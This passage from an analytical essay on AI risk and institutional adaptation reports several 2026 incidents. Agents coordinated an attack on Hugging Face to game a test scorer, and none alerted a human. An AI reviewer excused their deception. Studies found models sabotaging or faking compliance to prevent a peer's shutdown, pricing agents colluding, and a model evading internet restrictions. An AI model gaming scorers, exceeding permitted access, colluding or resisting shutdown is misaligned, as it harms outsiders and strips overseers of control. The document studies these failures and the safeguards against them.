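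Copies may also find it easier to trust one another. An AI system could get a fair idea of how its copy would react to an illegal proposal by considering how it would react itself, while a human plotter has to guess what a colleague will do. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson lists easy coordination among agents as one reason they are hard to manage, so his own account gives some reason to worry about copies.

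Copies can fail together without cooperating. The same post quotes Christiano's warning that people may eventually be unable to recover from "a correlated automation failure", in which many systems go wrong at once for the same reason. Suppose three AI systems run a city's electricity, water and hospitals, and each fails in one week out of 100. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same week about once in 19,000 years. If half of each system's failures come from a shared flaw, they will all fail together about once in four years.

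Companies can fail together too. In 2008 many banks got into trouble at once because they had made similar bets on American house prices, and governments that had not made those bets had to rescue them. One advantage of sharing a model is that a developer who finds a flaw in one copy can fix it in all of them, but this helps only if the flaw first appears somewhere harmless.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

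The July 2026 incident over which California sued OpenAI provides the best evidence so far of how copies respond to one another's misconduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

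OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness, but this was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some of those with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for others. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

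Most of the agents seem to have wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They were not trying to seize power. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. The agents had already worked out the correct answers, but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

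The agents were about equally strong and could read one another's plans, so they met two of the conditions for mutual restraint. Their tasks differed, but they had a common interest in finding a way to trick the scorer, which would help them all. Many did more than that interest required, running experiments that might ruin their own chances and whose results only others could use. Most of these volunteers had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they were giving up less than it might seem. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently gave in when another pressed it to keep its word. The investigators noticed no free-riding, a common weakness of human conspiracies.

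Although the agents were copies, they still had some of the usual coordination troubles of a large organisation. They overwrote one another's work, and one proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another impersonated a fellow agent by mistake, after which some began signing their messages to prove who had sent them.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few let this stop them. One concluded that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but carried on with the rest of the attack. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account that did not belong to it. A fellow agent that had played a leading part in starting the attack vetoed this as deceptive, and the email was apparently never sent. The agents could therefore restrain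 one another, but they rarely did so to protect outsiders.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. A few treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there. If 1,200 people each had an independent 0.5% chance of telling someone, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would be about 1 in 400. But people usually know whom to tell. The result would be stronger evidence that agents protect one another if OpenAI had given them an obvious way to report problems and they had ignored it.

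Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face, an outside company defending itself, locked out the rest the next day, and this was the only restraint known to have worked.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single internal research model, and the other 5 per cent on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Their readiness to help may have come from training. OpenAI says most of its agents are supposed to be isolated during training and testing, but it lets some delegate work and communicate. One of its researchers suggested to the investigators that this could explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers. If so, OpenAI could train its models differently, though it would lose some of the teamwork that makes groups of agents useful. The commenter raised this difficulty about making AI systems more cooperative.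 OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that communication between agents can create risk but is not a problem in itself. The safeguards on OpenAI's public products do not rely on agents reporting one another, and the report says they would have detected the incident as unsafe.

### AI systems that judge other AI systems

People could also assign some AI systems to watch others, as companies hire auditors. The investigators tried this because nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. One investigator half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

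Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look innocent. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of Sol, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A company would soon dismiss a human auditor who excused a fraud because the fraudster's colleagues had agreed to it.

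This does not show that Sol was protecting its fellow agents, since it also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a graph. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but expects that to change.

*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes how researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested more directly whether models protect one another. They gave seven advanced models instructions that would lead to another AI system being shut down, without asking them to protect that system. In one scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

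The paper *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* names eight models from six developers. All the models tested sometimes acted to save another model from being shut down. They made deliberate errors in their work, interfered with the shutdown, pretended to comply or tried to copy the other model elsewhere.

These results are a bad sign for using one model to police another, since reporting a model for serious misconduct may well lead to its shutdown. But a model that protects a blameless one might still report a dangerous one, as many people would. The scenarios were also invented, and although every model protected another at least sometimes, most may still have usually followed instructions.

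### Sellers that keep prices high

Economists have tested a milder form of collusion, in which AI agents set prices. Rival sellers protect customers by undercutting one another. If they stop, they have in effect formed a cartel, even if they never communicate.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, set prices over many rounds. They varied how far ahead each agent had to plan, how much it knew about its competitors' past prices, and which version of the model it used. In the table, a patient agent is one that they instructed to maximise profit over a long period:

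| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened the collusion considerably. A short-sighted agent has little reason to give up a sale today to avoid a price war next month. A difference in ability barely mattered, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers reduced collusion only once there were at least four, and prices were higher with three sellers than with two.

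All the agents in the table used versions of the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed the cheapest versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Each market had four sellers, which could see past prices but could not communicate. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. Profit is measured on a scale where 0 is what sellers would earn under normal competition and 1 is what a monopoly would earn.

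Four copies of Claude scored 0.79, four of Gemini 0.72, and DeepSeek 0.24. GPT scored −0.15, but customers did not benefit, because its prices usually rose above the monopoly price and many customers stopped buying.

Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and single-model markets 0.40, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A market with two copies of Gemini and two of Claude scored 0.92, higher than either model scored alone. When all four developers' models competed, the score fell to 0.02, though three of the 20 runs still came close to monopoly profits. Lee made seven such comparisons, and the fall is no longer statistically significant after correcting for that.

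The sellers had a strong incentive to compete. If three of them charged the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth charged 1.50, the fourth would raise its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34. But Claude and Gemini usually settled on a high price within the first 30 rounds and then rarely changed it. After that, when a rival started undercutting them, they lowered their own price only about a fifth of the time.

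These experiments show that models from different developers can have the same goal. Lee told every seller to maximise long-run profit, and high prices can benefit them all. An attempt to seize power would be different if the winner took everything, because the other systems and their owners would lose a lot by letting it succeed.

### Systems from rival developers

The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about rivals for the same reason. One developer ran all the agents, most of them were copies of one model, and they all had to pass the same kind of test. None worked for an owner who would have gained by exposing the others, as Google might have if its agents had met OpenAI's.

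Rival developers' systems may still have similar faults. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have reported similar hacking incidents. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. These reports make correlated failure more plausible, since developers who train their models in similar ways may get similar misbehaviour at about the same time. But no agents in these incidents were reported to have cooperated with a rival company's agents, so the incidents are not evidence of collusion between developers.

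Rivals may find it harder to notice misconduct than to find a reason to oppose it. OpenAI's agents could read every message on the board, while a Google or Anthropic system could see none of them. Hugging Face found out because it was the victim. A developer could have a rival's model read its agents' transcripts, so that no model had to judge its own copies. But this would expose research secrets to a competitor, and OpenAI removed some details even from the METR report to protect its intellectual property.

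Rules imposed from outside might work better than rivalry. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI-run firms decided how much of several products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each leaving a product to the other. Three of the pairs used two copies of one model, and three combined models from different developers. Lee notes that the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the others.

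With no rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs. Prohibiting it in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. In another 90 runs, a separate program monitored the market and applied penalties that the researchers had announced in advance, and severe collusion fell to five runs. The program did not need any firm to inform on its partner, but it had to see what the firms were doing, which was easy because their output was public. Agents that communicate in secret would be harder to catch, and somebody would have to set up the monitoring and penalties before they were needed.

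## Whether institutions can adapt in time

Societies have rarely been ready for the harm companies did, unlike the researchers who set penalties for AI-run firms in advance. More often, a company does harm, people find out, and legislators write a rule to prevent it from happening again. Optimists expect people to deal with AI the same way and think the harm done in the meantime will be bearable. AI risk proponents doubt there will be enough time to respond this way.

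### Attention, rules and repeals

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argues that many stories about AI catastrophe depend on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In one such story, by Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and a medical AI system breaks into a large computing cluster. The public forgets each event as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many others. Harm from a poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year would probably frighten them far more.

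Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert. President Joe Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless, and Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI systems became more capable. He put the chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035 at 60 to 90 per cent. Testers might, for example, question a model after altering its internal workings, or use a second model as a lie detector.

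Barnett predicts that governments will adopt rules, but does not claim that the tests would catch every deception. Barnett worries more about hasty and badly designed rules than about having none. For example, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to bypass copy protection even for people who infringed no copyright, and some critics think it discouraged cryptography research.

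Barnett was right that society would notice the risk, and people pay far more attention to AI now than in 2023. But a society that notices a risk can still undo its response to it. In November 2024, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety pledges they had made to the Biden administration, and only some said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

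### Resilience and the Flash Crash

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reliably identify the risks of AI before people use it. They prefer a policy of resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Governments can do much of this work before harm occurs, by setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report failures, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders, such as people who secure software, to adopt AI. These measures help with the "pacing problem", which is that ordinary lawmaking cannot keep up with technology.

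They also argue that resilience is safer than restricting powerful AI to a few developers. If most software relied on the same few models, a flaw in one would expose all its users. A society that counted on keeping a dangerous model locked up would also be badly prepared if somebody stole it.

One of the optimists' examples is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. American share prices fell steeply within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. During the fall, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover shortly afterwards. On 10 June regulators approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading for five minutes if a price moved at least 10 per cent within five minutes.

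Regulators took 35 days to approve this rule and almost five months to publish an explanation of the crash. But once the rule was in place, trading could stop without a meeting, because people had already decided what would trigger a halt. Slow institutions can therefore control a fast process if they know what kind of trouble to expect.

The crash was also a fairly easy case. The exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades, and regulators could correct their mistakes later. On 24 August 2015 a successor to the 2010 rule halted trading nearly 1,300 times, and the exchanges afterwards changed how trading restarts. Resilience works well when enough of a society survives to make such repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of the policies they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing those policies cautiously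 and being ready to change course.

### The timing condition

Three lengths of time determine whether institutions can adapt. D is the time from the start of a problem until people with the power to act know about it. R is the time from then until their response takes effect. T is the time from the start of the problem until an irreversible failure. Institutions adapt in time only if:

D + R < T

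Responding quickly doesn't help if detection is too slow. A regulator that can shut down any AI system within a minute but takes a year to discover that something is wrong will still fail to prevent a catastrophe that develops in six months.

A company can delay the detection of a problem it causes by hiding evidence, and delay the response by lobbying against new laws. An AI system might do the same, and a more capable one might also shorten the time institutions have to act before it is too late. Nobody knows in advance how long that time will be, so people who wait for clear proof of danger are betting that it is long.

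### Two companies that governments controlled late

The East India Company, an English trading company founded in 1600, began its conquest of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. It gained the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765 and kept collecting them during a famine in 1769 and 1770 that killed, by some estimates, a third of the population. Parliament opened inquiries in 1772 and passed a first law to regulate the company in 1773, when the company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy. A 1784 law put the company's political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the company's rule in India in 1858, after a large rebellion the year before.

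Cigarettes became a mass product after James Bonsack patented a rolling machine in the early 1880s. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies promised in 1954 to cooperate with public health officials, but spent decades casting doubt on the evidence. Congress required warnings on packets in 1965. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration broad power to regulate tobacco.

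| | East India Company in Bengal | American cigarette companies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | 1757 | 1880s |
| Strong evidence reaches people who can act | 1772 | 1950 |
| First national law restricting the companies | 1773 | 1965 |
| Broad government control | 1858 | 2009 |

Detection and response together took 101 years for the East India Company and more than 120 for the cigarette companies. For the East India Company, detection took only about 15 years and the response took 86. Detection was slow for cigarettes because lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, and the companies' resistance then helped stretch the response to 59 years.

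The condition held in both cases only because T was extremely long. The East India Company had a large army in India, but it never came close to overthrowing the British government. Cigarettes killed customers one at a time, which always left enough people to study the deaths and change the law. Humanity survived these harms, but many people died from them. In 2014 the US Surgeon General estimated that smoking had caused more than 20 million premature deaths in the United States since 1964. People in Bengal had no vote in Parliament, and when company rule ended, the British Crown ruled them until 1947.

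These histories support the optimists' claim that governments can eventually control rich and harmful companies, but do not show that they can do so quickly. Legislators had little reason to hurry, with no deadline and powerful companies lobbying them, so the delays do not show that control must take decades. The response to the Flash Crash took weeks. But if T for advanced AI were five years, institutions would have to act more than 20 times as fast as they did with either the East India Company or cigarettes.

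### Speed of reaction

Miles distinguishes a system's throughput, the amount of work it completes in a given period, from its latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. An insurance company with twice as many claims handlers can settle roughly twice as many claims a month. But each claim has to pass from one desk to the next, so a customer may still wait three weeks.

Companies can get an enormous amount done, but they usually react more slowly than one person would, because people have to arrange meetings and get approval. Miles thinks this slowness lets governments keep up with them. If a company needs two years to build a plant, a legislature that takes a year to pass a law can still ban the plant before it is finished.

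An AI system could have both high throughput and low latency. If a regulator takes 30 days to respond and a system works 100 times as fast as a person, the system can do 3,000 days' worth of a person's work, or more than eight years' worth, before the response arrives. One agent in the Hugging Face attack allowed 40 seconds for objections, which is too little time for any government department to raise one.

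But a plan can go no faster than its slowest necessary step. A system that needs a new chip factory must wait years for it, however quickly the system thinks, and inspectors will have time to visit the building site, but a system that only has to break into computers avoids that wait. T therefore depends a good deal on what an AI system would have to do in the physical world to cause an irreversible failure. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the slow steps, while AI risk proponents expect a very capable system to find ways around many of them.

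### Institutions that use AI

Optimists can reply that institutions will also use AI, and so speed up along with the systems they regulate. AI companies have already begun to do this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continually trying to escape its containment, so that staff can find weaknesses first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring OpenAI's models takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models themselves use. A rival could save the money spent on that computing power by skipping the monitoring.

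Institutions also have slow steps. If a regulator needs 60 days to detect a problem, 30 to decide what to do and 10 to enforce the decision, AI that made detection and enforcement instant would still leave a 30-day delay. AI could make the decision too, but people would then rely on AI systems to decide when to stop other AI systems. That would be risky if the two had similar faults. OpenAI's model showed one such fault when it readily excused the agents whose transcripts it reviewed.

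Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that courts answer legal questions about AI agents slowly, after the event, and with little connection to the digital systems involved. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company and tying it to legal terms that software can read. When an agent acts, the software would check the act against those terms and the current law, and the agent's authority could be revoked. Urgent decisions would not have to wait for courts, which could settle any dispute later. This would apply the principle of the stock-market circuit breaker to law in general, but lawfulness is much harder to measure than share prices. They also list agents outside the framework as one of its limits, and how to test it in practice as an open question.

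Institutions may also control adoption less than they appear to. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy complex prediction tools, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They mostly did so without going through their hospitals, which cannot adapt their safety rules to tools they do not know their staff are using.

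The same reply cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. This gives optimists some support, since it shows that officials are willing to use the technology. But using AI for tasks such as drafting letters does not make legislatures pass laws any faster.

### Systems that look safe until they fail

Trial and error works only if engineers can see what went wrong in one version and fix it in the next. Jenner and Treutlein think that trial and error could stop working for AI before people have learned to make very capable systems safe. People might drift slowly into a future with almost nothing of value because they fail to notice that results are getting worse. Safety methods might also work well up to some level of AI ability and then fail quite suddenly.

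They borrow an example of an AI system that has tampered with all the sensors people use to check on it, so the readings look good whether or not anything has gone wrong. D is then at least as long as T, and even an instant response would come too late. The cigarette companies, by contrast, could dispute what the lung cancer statistics meant but could not alter the death certificates.

Jenner and Treutlein do not find gradual progress very reassuring, because the extra time it gives people is useful only if they learn from it. One commenter on their reply to Grace was fairly sceptical that AI would advance very suddenly, but still worried that society might waste several years of clear warnings.

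Barnett's answer to the problem of hidden faults is that researchers can deliberately train small models to deceive, then study how hard the deception is to detect. If it is very hard, they can show regulators the evidence before anyone deploys a dangerous system.

This is a good answer if deception in the laboratory resembles deception in much more capable systems. The many visible failures of 2026 also support Barnett's argument. But a system that successfully hid its aims would not appear among those failures, so they cannot show how common such systems are.

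Institutions may also have less time than Barnett expected in 2023. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports what Christiano said a day after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought that if AI systems took over AI research completely, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from a proposal in April 2021 to a law in force in August 2024. If Christiano is right about the pace, legislators who begin only after the research is fully automated will probably be too late.

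### Governments have no overseer

The optimists' defence relies on governments to restrain companies, but no higher authority restrains governments. This strengthens the point in *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* that states are the strongest human organisations. If companies have been tolerable mainly because states are stronger, their record is little evidence of how an agent would behave if nothing could overrule it.

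Nuclear weapons show how states behave when no one can compel them. The United States built and used the first ones in 1945. By 1986 the world had about 70,000, most of them American or Soviet. The two governments later dismantled most of their weapons, partly under treaties, because both saw an advantage in it. New START, the last treaty that limited their long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026.

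With nuclear weapons, T could be less than an hour. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged within minutes that it was a false alarm. A faster, automatic response might have started a war. A fast response is therefore safe only when people can reverse it. Nobody can undo a missile strike, but a stock exchange can reopen after a needless halt, and an AI company can restart a training run.

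Optimists can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years.

States face some restraints. Voters in a democracy can remove a government, other countries can oppose it, and its officials can refuse to obey. None of these works quickly, and they work worst when a government believes that its rivals will gain from any delay, as it may with AI. According to AI Futures Project, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, so the state that would regulate these companies is also their customer. Governments may still control AI companies, but optimists need a reason to expect that they will want to.

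### Company safeguards in 2026

Companies and governments announced many new safeguards in 2026, but an announcement is only a promise. Better evidence that a safeguard works would be a case in which it prevented harm, or a test by someone who did not design it.

OpenAI had written rules before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety practices matched new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its older Preparedness Framework, the company promised to halt development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk until suitable safeguards had been specified. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported experts' concern that the models in the July attack might have reached that level. The Next Web reports that OpenAI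 is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI may have good reasons, but a limit restrains a company less if the company can redefine it after a model may have crossed it.

OpenAI's new halt system addresses a failure that occurred in September, when a research model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the company's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

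On 9 November, 50 days after the incident, OpenAI announced the system, called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. A monitoring system can withdraw that permission, which cuts off the job's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every job.

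This design is sensible because it does not rely on each research program to shut itself down. It is about 250 times as fast as the September shutdown, but the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an order to stop. If staff had spent two hours deciding in September and half an hour stopping the run, the new system would have saved them only the half hour. It would save much more if the monitoring software sent the order automatically. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and has not said how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

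At Anthropic, detecting the problem was the slow part. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms.

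CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated testing, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The police department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) adds that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

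The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and never reached the detectives. This is a small example of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since an ordinary part of the website limited the damage without anyone knowing that an AI system was involved. But 72 days is a long time for a developer not to know what its own model has done, especially when the model was not trying to hide it.

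### Government rules in 2026

Reporting rules might shorten such delays, but the European Union's rules leave gaps. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss like OpenAI's September incident would not obviously count. Yet if the full disaster might be irreversible, regulators need reports of near misses more than any others.

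For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, companies usually have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A company that took 72 days to notice a problem could still meet that deadline, so the rule does little to speed up detection.

In the United States, the main federal response in 2026 was voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies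 should police themselves.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committee to meet by the same day to review compliance.

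The accord came 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, far faster than the response to tobacco. But the auditors' deadline is more than five months after the attack, and as of 5 December none of the agreed dates had arrived, so nobody could yet judge the results. An external auditor might well speed up detection if the companies let it examine their unreleased models, but each company would still decide what to do about anything the auditor found.
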